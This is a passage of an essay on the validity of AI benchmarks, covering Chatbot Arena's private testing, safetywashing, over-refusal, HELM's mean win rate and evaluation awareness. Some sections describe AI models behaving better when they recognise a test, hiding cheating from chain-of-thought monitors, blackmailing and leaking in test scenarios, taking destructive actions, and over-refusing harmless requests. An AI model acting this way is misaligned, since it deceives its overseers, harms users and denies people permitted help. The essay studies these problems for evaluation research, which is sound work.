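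"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and then published the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google, but none from an academic laboratory. The paper identified who had made each anonymous model by asking the model itself, which TechCrunch called an important limitation because models can answer wrongly.

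Companies also receive visitors' questions when their models take part, and Singh and colleagues found that most of this data went to a few companies. They estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, shared 29.7%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a start-up, was 3.3%. The data helps companies prepare their models because some questions come up again. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January.

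Singh and colleagues estimated how much the Arena's data helps by training three copies of a small model for the same number of steps, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against a Meta model of similar size. The abstract's "112%" is the relative increase from the first figure to the last. On MMLU, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena examples did not make the model better at everything.

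The site's operators, who by then called it LMArena, pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that no human voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues had anticipated the objection, noting that ArenaHard orders models almost exactly as the live votes do, with a correlation of 98.6%. That correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena data, since the training could teach it to write answers that GPT-4o favors more than people do. The experiment makes a large gain in live votes plausible but doesn't measure one.

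### Why the best of many scores is too high

Luck alone raises the best of several scores, as in the ImageNet example with 1,000 equally accurate programs. Suppose a company submits identical copies of one model, and each copy's measured rating differs from the true rating by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, or a published margin of about 20 points either way. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best copy's measured rating will exceed the true rating by the average amounts in the middle column.

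| Versions tested | Average gain, identical versions | Average gain, versions that differ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 13 |
| 10 | 15 | 34 |
| 27 | 20 | 45 |
| 50 | 22 | 50 |

In the right-hand column, the versions also differ in their true appeal to voters, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 22 points (the square root of 10² + 20²), so choosing among versions gains more. Differences in true appeal account for four fifths of the variance, so of the 45 points gained with 27 versions, 36 reflect greater appeal to voters and 9 are luck.

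Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so their scores were not evidence of a difference in quality. This is correct, but a company that can publish the higher score still benefits from the noise.

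The two sides disagreed more sharply about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage of their paper and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. The middle column gives the same gain if more votes cut the standard deviation of the error to 5 points, so LMArena's estimate is reasonable for luck alone. Even 11 points would have lifted the tenth-placed model to fourth in the November 2026 ranking.

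LMArena argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best version. This argument holds if votes measure quality. But if a version wins more votes because it flatters people, it will keep its lead as new votes come in, and the company will have used the site to find its most flattering version.

LMArena also denied favouring anyone. It wrote that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine.

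### Llama 4

Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models Meta released in April 2025, reached second place. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report, users were puzzled because they found Maverick worse than models ranked below it. The ranked model, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one they could download.

In a statement reproduced on the programmer Willison's blog (2025), the operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, promised to change their rules, and added the released version to the site. The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* reports that the released version did significantly worse.

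The second-place ranking was misleading because it belonged to an experimental version that the public could not use. Voters may well have kept preferring that version, so more votes would not necessarily have corrected the ranking. Users first noticed the problem by comparing the ranking with their own experience, and the operators confirmed it by testing the released model.

### Style control and what voters miss

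The operators had already found that voters reward presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry calculation: length, and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length, they use

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so that 20 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) count for much more in a short answer than in a long one. A's chance of winning then depends on the rating gap plus γz, where γ is a number estimated from the votes. If longer answers win more often than the models' ratings would predict, γ is positive, and the calculation no longer credits that advantage to the model.

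Length had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model that had ranked near the top, fell below most of the leading models once the calculation took style into account. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose and tied for first on hard questions. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a newsletter article whose author read the votes, offers two explanations for the original result: GPT-4o-mini often wrote lists, and Claude often refused requests. The style features account for the lists but not the refusals.

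Li and colleagues warn that the method cannot completely separate style from substance. For example, an answer to a reasoning question may be long because it shows its steps, and those steps may also make it better. The method also corrects only for the features it measures. After the operators noticed that newer models sounded more emotional, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) added emojis and positive or negative tone to those features. The shift is what one would expect if developers had turned to emotion because length no longer improved their rankings, though nobody has shown that this happened.

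Style control does not correct for false statements that a voter believes. To test for these, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students at Berkeley judge a random sample of contests without knowing which model had written which answer. The students spent three to five minutes on each contest, checking facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of this difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

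They took the result as support for the votes, and 73% is far better than chance. But the voters' mistakes seem to have favoured the weaker model. GPT-4-Turbo beat the much smaller Llama-2-13B in 81% of the voters' decisions, compared with 87% and 89% of the two students'. Under the rating formula, those win rates imply a gap of about 254 points for the voters and about 330 and 370 for the students. The test was small and used old models, but it is a direct case of expert review exposing something the score had missed. The students' judgements were used to validate the ranking and did not change it.

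Voters may have become worse at catching errors since then, because stronger models make fewer obvious ones. They also see little of a model before they vote. In the data from 2023 and early 2024, the average conversation had 1.3 turns. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers, and acknowledged that the site assessed helpfulness and overlooked safety. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical questions, and so are weak evidence of how models handle long tasks with serious consequences. That is probably too harsh for programming questions, where a visitor can run the code, but it fits medical or legal questions well. User approval of this kind can also be used to train models, as it was in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

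### The platform in late 2026

The site has been called Arena since January 2026. By 21 August, its text ranking rested on more than 7.9 million votes on 394 models, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026), a report by an Iranian news agency. The report adds that Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks for each model and that in 2026 it introduced a factuality measure, which extracts checkable claims from answers and verifies them. The factuality measure directly addresses what the Berkeley students found, but it appears separately beside the preference score, so readers still have to look at it.

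Arena has also changed its rules. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site's policy as of late October 2026, requires a company that publicly previews a model on the site to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can be tested again. This closes the loophole that Meta used. If votes came in before a model's release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived. As with the private part of a Kaggle test set, the company did not have these new votes when it chose which version to publish, so in the example above they would remove the 9 points of luck and leave the 36 points of voter appeal. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

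Singh and colleagues also asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to set a public limit on private testing, for example three versions at a time. Arena has made neither change. Companies can still test several versions, subject to the site's capacity, and Arena privately reports the results to them and shares conversation data from the tests to help them improve their models. The current rules therefore deal with lucky scores and substituted models, but a company with many versions to test can still learn more than its rivals about what wins votes.

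### Whether anyone was captured

Meta's conduct may not be value capture. If its managers had come to believe that winning votes made a model good, they would have had good reason to release the version that won them. Instead, they published one version's rank and released another, which suggests that they wanted the publicity of a high rank but kept their own view of what to release. Nguyen describes law school administrators who similarly respond to incentives without necessarily changing their values.

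The best evidence about people who read the rankings is *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026), a small study based on interviews of 30 to 45 minutes with eight computer science researchers. Three worked on natural language processing (the field that builds language models), two on human-computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another area. All were students or postdoctoral researchers recruited through the University of Waterloo and personal contacts. One member of the research team conducted the interviews and sorted the transcripts into themes.

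Seven of the eight interviewees said they chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues and others they trusted. Seven knew that companies could game fixed benchmarks, and one mentioned the Llama 4 episode. All eight preferred rankings by human vote to fixed tests. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a paradox in which researchers distrust leaderboards but keep using them as "weak priors", or starting beliefs they expect to revise. One interviewee used the ranking this way, to narrow down which models to try.

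The paradox is less widespread than the paper's summary suggests. Sadeghi and colleagues write that all eight interviewees showed it, but in their count of themes, six expressed scepticism and only three used leaderboards as a filter. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the interviewer showed everyone a short guide to the different types, so some of the eight preferences for voting were probably first impressions. Eight people from one university can't show how common any of this is, and the study relied on their accounts of what they did rather than observing them choose a model.

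The researchers who did use rankings mostly fit the pattern of controlled proxy use, because they let their own judgement overrule the ranking. They took a shortlist from the leaderboard, ran the models on their own data and kept whichever worked best. Several waited weeks or months before trying a newly top-ranked model, and some stayed with an older one that was good enough. However, their control was incomplete because they tested only the shortlisted models, so they could miss one that suited their work if the ranking left it out.

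The NLP researchers had less freedom when they wrote papers. All three said that reviewers expect comparisons with the highest-ranked models, and one said reviewers had asked for larger models than a university could afford to run. None of the researchers in other fields reported this pressure. An NLP researcher can therefore doubt the rankings in private and still design experiments around them, because the field's reviewers apply the metric. This is close to application capture of a group, although the pressure concerns top scores in general and the study doesn't link it to Chatbot Arena.

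Buyers outside research may rely more on the votes, since few have their own test data. TechCentral's *AI Barometer* (2026), a South African buyer's guide, warns that users vote for answers they like, which may not be correct, and then uses Arena's ranking to choose the best everyday assistant. The top ten models were within about 30 points of each other, so the guide recommended that businesses choose by price. That was sensible given the small margin, but the guide did not check whether the models' answers were true.

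In February 2026 Arena released Max, a service that chooses the model for its users. It sends each question to the model rated most capable, based on more than five million votes. Users never see the ranking, so they have no occasion to doubt it. They can still notice a bad answer, as Maverick's users did, but only if they can recognise the fault.

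## Safety benchmarks: scores that track something other than safety

Researchers have also used Chatbot Arena's votes as a measure of safety. If a well-aligned model does what people want, winning votes looks like evidence of alignment. Developers publish many other safety scores, including scores for honesty, bias and whether a model will help with a crime. The value behind all of them is that the model should not cause harm. Some of these scores now have legal consequences. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 critiques of benchmarks, that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

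### The safetywashing study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measured anything that ordinary capability benchmarks did not. Safetywashing is their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. For example, a company might train a larger model, see its honesty test score rise along with all its other scores, and announce progress on safety.

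They began by giving each model a single capability score. They took its results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of zero and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then found the weights that spread the models out most:

capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is a rescaled result and each w is a weight. Across 26 chat models, this one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in all the results. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models in the set, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

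Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, reversing scores where needed so that higher always meant safer. They compared each ranking with the capability ranking by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark with a correlation near 0.68 was hard to tell apart from a capability benchmark. The researchers counted correlations below 0.40 as low.

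| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round a model's rules | −0.31 |
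| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capability. ETHICS scores did, probably because the benchmark tests whether a model can identify what people consider right, which a model trained on enough text can do whether or not it acts accordingly. Tests of how models behave gave lower or negative correlations, but Ren and colleagues warn against treating this as a rule, because plausible arguments about which tests would track capability had often been wrong.

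Calibration gives the clearest view of how a capability can enter a safety score. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The Brier score, for which lower is better, averages the squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the result, counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a model that always states the same confidence c and is right a fraction p of the time,

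Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term of the Brier score is the calibration error, and the second depends only on accuracy. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time but reports 100% confidence, while a weak model is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence. The strong model scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 and the weak one 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the overconfident model ranks above the well-calibrated one on a test meant to measure calibration. Across the chat models, rankings by Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU. Measuring the calibration error alone reduced that correlation to 0.20.

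A benchmark's makers can't prevent such mix-ups by warning against them. BBQ, a test of social bias, asks questions about people from different groups. Some questions are ambiguous because the text doesn't settle the answer, which leaves room for a stereotype. For comparison, BBQ also includes questions that the text does settle. According to Ren and colleagues, developers including Google DeepMind reported results on these comparison questions as safety results, even though the scores had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

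### What the correlations prove

A score can rise with capability and still measure safety, because a model that makes fewer mistakes will cause fewer accidents, and one that knows more will repeat fewer falsehoods. Ren and colleagues accept this, but they object to developers who take credit for safety work when they have only built a stronger model. They advise researchers to leave problems that improve with capability to the general progress of the field. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the study, gives the same advice: "Focus on safety problems that aren't solved with scale."

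The correlations are also limited as evidence about causes. The companies that can afford the largest models may also spend the most on safety training, in which case the two scores would rise together even if capability contributed nothing to safety. A low correlation also proves little, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because a benchmark that produced random scores would have a correlation near zero. They recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability and that designers try to keep it low. If reviewers came to demand a low correlation, it would become another target, and designers could meet it with a noisy test.

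Two studies from 2026 repeat parts of this work on newer models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety. They expected tests of the same trait to rank models in a similar order, and tests of different traits to agree less. Bias tests often failed to agree with one another, as did tests of whether a model can recognise unsafe content. Like Ren and colleagues, they found that some safety benchmarks, including those on ethics and bias, had more in common with capability benchmarks than with each other. The main results held separately for models released before and after October 2024.

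The accuracy score on BBQ, a bias benchmark, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. This score is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

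Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks that used a language model as the judge resembled one another more than benchmarks that claimed to test the same thing. A second or third safety benchmark may therefore add little if the same kind of judge scores them all, as with the two measures that shared an error in the V + E example. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between safety tests doesn't prove that the tests are bad, because a word such as "bias" may cover several unrelated problems.

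*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It compared their capability, measured by MMLU and GPQA, with how often they avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models the correlation was −0.44, so the more capable ones tended to behave worse. In an extended set of 40 models it was −0.16, although the uncertainty was too wide to confirm a real change. A correlation between safety and capability can thus depend heavily on which models are in the sample, including in the original study.

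Models of similar capability from different developers also differed in safety. This is consistent with developers' choices affecting safety directly, not only through capability, though Wang and colleagues don't claim to have shown the cause.

Their results include the opposite mistake to safetywashing, taking a weak model for a safe one. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks and scores how much of each task it completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. The safest of the 18 models by this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, which was also among the weakest on GPQA. It may have refused the tasks or failed at them, and a buyer can't tell which from the score alone.

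### Refusal as a target

A developer can raise some safety scores simply by making a model refuse more often. Refusal benchmarks count how many harmful requests a model refuses. A model trained to score well on them may start to over-refuse, meaning that it refuses harmless requests that look similar to harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

Suppose a model gives every request a danger rating and refuses anything above a threshold. Ratings for harmless requests follow a bell curve around 0, and ratings for harmful ones follow a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The developer can make the model refuse more harmful requests by lowering the threshold, or by improving the model's judgement so that harmful requests average 3 instead of 2.

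| Model | Threshold | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Same judgement, lower threshold | 0 | 98% | 50% |
| Better judgement | 1 | 98% | 16% |

A benchmark that counts only refusals of harmful requests can give two models the same score even if one of them refuses half of its harmless requests. Paired tests such as OR-Bench and XSTest also count refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If a developer makes a model refuse more readily, its score on harmful requests improves and its score on harmless ones gets worse, whereas better judgement can improve one score without lowering the other.

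Desai and colleagues found that this second measurement adds information. Models that did better on refusal tended strongly to do worse on over-refusal, which fits the idea that many of them differ more in their threshold for refusing than in their judgement. A single underlying trait predicted answers to individual questions less well for refusal and over-refusal than for any other pair of subjects. Unlike BBQ, OR-Bench agreed far better with other tests of over-refusal than with tests of reasoning or knowledge.

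The same fault can hide in a formula. R-Judge shows a model records of agents at work and asks it to label each one safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that labels every record "unsafe" has a recall of 1. Its precision is 0.527, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so its F1 is 1.054 / 1.527 = 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this score beat five of the 21 real models they tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The program's balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

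Measures of caution do not always trade off against each other. In their first seven models, Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between completing few harmful tasks and recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 would have shown a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

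Paired tests meet the first condition for reducing value capture because they reveal an error that the refusal rate doesn't show. They don't settle how to weigh the two errors. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, lowering the threshold in the example stops about 136 more harmful requests in every million and refuses about 341,000 more harmless ones. That tradeoff would be absurd for preventing mild insults but perhaps worth it for preventing help with a biological weapon. Averaging the two scores makes this choice implicitly, through the weights.

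### Behaviour under test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way during a test as in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. If the model is more careful when it recognises a test, the score measures only its behaviour under test.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. A small calculation shows why such a rise matters. Imagine a model that misbehaves in 10% of the cases it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises a fraction a of its tests, then

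measured misbehaviour = a × 1% + (1 − a) × 10%

When the model recognises 2% of test cases as tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 9.8%. When it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate is 8.1%, and at 80% it would be 2.8%. The model seems to become safer as the measured rate falls, but it still misbehaves in 10% of real cases. Fresh, secret questions like those that protected Kaggle's rankings don't remove this error, because a model can recognise a new question as a test without having seen it before.

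A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognition and changed behaviour as separate questions, and examines whether apparent awareness is only a reaction to question format. It concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

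Anthropic's system cards describe one way to adjust for the problem. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, evaluators identified patterns of activity in the model that represented the thought of being tested, suppressed them and ran the tests again. The card, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, and limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic inferred that the model might take part in harmful misuse more often in real use than its tests suggested.

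The card also offers a more reassuring explanation. Suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises a suspicious request, in which case it would also protect the model in real use. Suppressing that suspicion would then remove a working safeguard and make the model look less safe than it is. Mowshowitz also reports that the adjustment made the model mention being tested less often, but had much less effect on its unspoken awareness of being tested.

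Later cards have not solved this problem. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that this model mentioned being tested more often than its recent predecessors, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong, so its staff had to judge which measure to believe. The summary in Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in a copy published as *Claude Fable 5*, calls the rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded "significant". It also says that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), but still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user, which the outside score alone would not have revealed.

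*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, praises the card's frank discussion of its limits but argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness. It also objects that most of the evaluators were models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It argues that some of the card's conclusions are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

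Evaluators can also work on the tests instead of the model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool that measures how easily models recognise a given benchmark as a test, using records of tests and real use for comparison. A laboratory could then give less weight to results from the most recognisable tests, or rebuild those tests.

The rate of awareness could itself become a target. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that evaluators should not aim simply to reduce the total number of times a model mentions being tested. A model that thinks it is being tested for capabilities behaves differently from one that suspects a safety test, so the total could fall while the thoughts that distort the result remain. The paper recommends that evaluators report each kind of awareness separately.

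### Keeping a measure out of training

Much of the evidence about test awareness comes from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Evaluators check it for suspicions of being tested, plans to cheat and misunderstandings of the instructions. These signs are useful as long as the written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answer, which may no longer be true after training that rewards harmless-looking reasoning.

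Suppose a model cheats on 50 of 1,000 tasks and reveals the cheating in its reasoning on 40 of them. A monitor that reads the reasoning raises 40 alarms. The developer then trains the model to avoid alarms, and the number falls to 4. The model may now cheat on 5 tasks and reveal 4 of them, or it may still cheat on 50 and reveal only 4. The number of alarms is the same in both cases, so the developer can no longer use it to tell whether the model cheats less or hides its cheating more often.

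The remedy is to keep the monitor's result out of training. If nothing in training rewards clean reasoning, a fall in alarms is better evidence of a fall in cheating. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it hides the chain of thought from the programs that grade a model's work. Those programs then can't reward or punish the reasoning. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 also refers to a "practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought".

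This resembles Kaggle's private test set, except that a safety team has to act as soon as the monitor reveals cheating, and acting puts indirect pressure on the measure. A developer who tries ten training methods and keeps the one that raises the fewest alarms has selected for clean reasoning, even though no grader saw it. Investigating the cause of each alarm is safer. If the model cheated because a task was impossible to complete honestly, the developer can repair the task, then check by other means whether the cheating has stopped.

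Hiding the reasoning from graders also can't guarantee that it will stay readable. OpenAI has reported reduced monitorability, meaning that a monitor can learn less about a model's conduct from its reasoning. This is possibly because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding a certain kind of answer may also change the reasoning. More capable models may also need to write down less. A monitor can only read what the model writes, which is the first objection to relying on the chain of thought in the LessWrong critique of Opus 4.8. The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that unwritten awareness occurs in practice.

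A developer that keeps a model's reasoning out of training gives up a signal that might have made the model safer. Penalizing a plan to deceive a user, for example, might sometimes remove the deception. The argument for leaving the reasoning out is that nobody could then check whether the deception was gone, and an undetected failure may do more harm than slower improvement.

The practice also depends on self-discipline that outsiders can't easily verify. Ren and colleagues found that such restraint has rarely lasted in benchmarking. Early research on image recognition under poor conditions used metrics that corrected for a model's general accuracy, but later work returned to metrics that did not. Ren and colleagues expect the pressure to break a norm to grow as the measure it protects becomes more popular.

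Of the remedies for safety scores, a withheld measure most directly addresses the third condition for reducing capture, that a remedy should keep working after people know that it counts. OpenAI's reports of reduced monitorability suggest that a withheld measure can still weaken, so a developer should keep testing whether a model's reasoning predicts what the model does.

### Scoring alignment without a formula

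The philosopher Travis LaCroix doubts that anyone can measure alignment in general. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argued that it is impossible to benchmark whether a system is ethical, and proposed talking about the values of particular people instead. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, extends the argument to alignment. He argues that an alignment score would have to measure the gap between what a system optimises and what people really want from it, which requires putting the real goal into formal terms. Developers use proxies because they can't do that. If they could measure the gap reliably, they could use that measure to design a better proxy, and the original problem would largely disappear. He concludes that for sufficiently complex goals, measuring the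 degree of misalignment is "impossible in principle".

He makes an exception for narrow goals that are easy to formalise, such as predicting the shape of a protein. He thinks having such a goal partly explains the success of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-prediction system. The stated goal of predictive policing, by contrast, is to reduce crime, but developers can't observe future crime, so they use past arrests, which depend on where the police have already been looking.

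The argument works against any claim to have captured alignment in a single number, but it is less convincing against partial measures. Blackmailing a user is clearly bad even without a formula for good conduct, and a count of blackmail attempts can show that one model is worse than another in that respect. The withheld chain of thought also contradicts one step in the argument, because it shows that a measure can be informative without offering a better proxy to train on. It can help to measure misalignment only while developers don't use it to design the training objective.

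*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a direct counterexample. Its method scores how well each model in a group follows a constitution, a written description of a system of values. The models judge one another's responses to a range of scenarios, and an algorithm combines the judgements into scores. No one has to supply correct answers. The scores agreed closely with human judgements of the same models, and the method could also recover the models' ranking on GPQA without the answer key.

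This shows that people can compare models on a value they haven't formalised, at least when they have agreed on a description of it. The models may still share blind spots, and human judges may have some of the same ones. LaCroix's other question also remains open, because a model can follow a company's constitution faithfully and still be bad for the people who had no say in writing it.

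## HELM, capability indices and METR's time horizon: reporting several numbers

If one score gives too narrow a view of a model, evaluators can publish several. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) tried this in 2022 with HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models. HELM tested 30 language models from 12 organisations on 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions or summarising a text. The researchers tried to measure seven qualities on each scenario:

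- accuracy: how often the model is right
- calibration: whether its confidence matches its accuracy
- robustness: how accurate it remains when the input contains, for example, typing errors
- fairness: how accurate it remains when, for example, the dialect changes
- bias: whether its text favours some social groups over others
- toxicity: whether its text is offensive
- efficiency: how much time and computing it needs

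In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) wrote that most benchmarks reported accuracy, and that other qualities were tested on separate datasets or not at all. They wanted to measure accuracy and six other qualities on the same scenarios, so that readers would see the trade-offs and would not treat the other six as secondary. They measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of scenario and quality, and listed important things that HELM still left out.

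HELM also tested models on the same scenarios under the same conditions. Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. HELM raised that average to 96%.

The extra measurements showed weaknesses that accuracy alone would have hidden. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had the third-best accuracy on questions about stories, at 72.6%, but that fell to 38.9% when the researchers altered the inputs slightly. OPT, a Meta model, predicted the text of tweets better than any other model, but did much worse on African American English than on White English.

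Across the scenarios, accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated, partly because HELM's robustness and fairness scores are accuracy scores on altered inputs. The seven metrics therefore gave readers fewer than seven independent pieces of evidence. Liang and colleagues documented the weaknesses but did not report whether anyone chose a different model because of them.

### Mean win rate

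HELM reports up to 98 results for each of 30 models, which is too many for most people who want to pick one. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes how HELM ranked models by their mean win rate. A model's win rate on a scenario is the share of the other models that it beats, and its mean win rate is the average over all scenarios.

Suppose that models A and B take three tests. A wins the first two and B wins the third, so A leads by 2/3 to 1/3. Two weaker models, C and D, then join the ranking:

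| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 55 |
| 2 | 85 | 75 | 50 | 52 |
| 3 | 69 | 72 | 71 | 70 |
| Mean score | 81.3 | 75.7 | 60.3 | 59.0 |
| Mean win rate | 6/9 | 7/9 | 3/9 | 2/9 |

A beats all three rivals on the first two tests and none on the third, which gives (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 6/9. B beats two of its three rivals on the first two tests and all three on the third, which gives (2/3 + 2/3 + 1) / 3 = 7/9. B now leads, although neither A's nor B's scores have changed.

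The order changed because C and D scored between A and B on the third test. Each of A's ten-point leads over B gives it only one more win than B, while B's three-point lead now gives it three more than A. New models join often enough for this to matter. A single HELM update added seven to the existing 37. A company could also exploit the method by entering weak models that score between its main model and a rival on the main model's best test.

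Later editions of HELM changed how they summarised results. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) introduced a lighter test of general capabilities, inspired by the simplicity of another public leaderboard. *VHELM* (2024), an edition for models that handle images, still put the mean win rate in the first column of its results. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025) selected one scenario for each capability, and Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) summarised its results by mean score.

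A mean score avoids the fault in the example, because A's average of 81.3 does not depend on C and D. But people can't sensibly average seconds with percentages, and a test with widely spread scores affects the result more than one on which all models score alike. A mean score therefore works best when the tests measure similar things, but HELM began as an attempt to measure different things.

Every HELM leaderboard still publishes the models' full requests and responses, so a reader who doubts a summary can check it. This helps with controlled proxy use if someone does check. HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

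### Diverse tests and unstable rankings

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares multi-task benchmarks to elections, with tests as voters and models as candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting method can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. The mean win rate violates one of these conditions, that the order of two candidates should not depend on a third.

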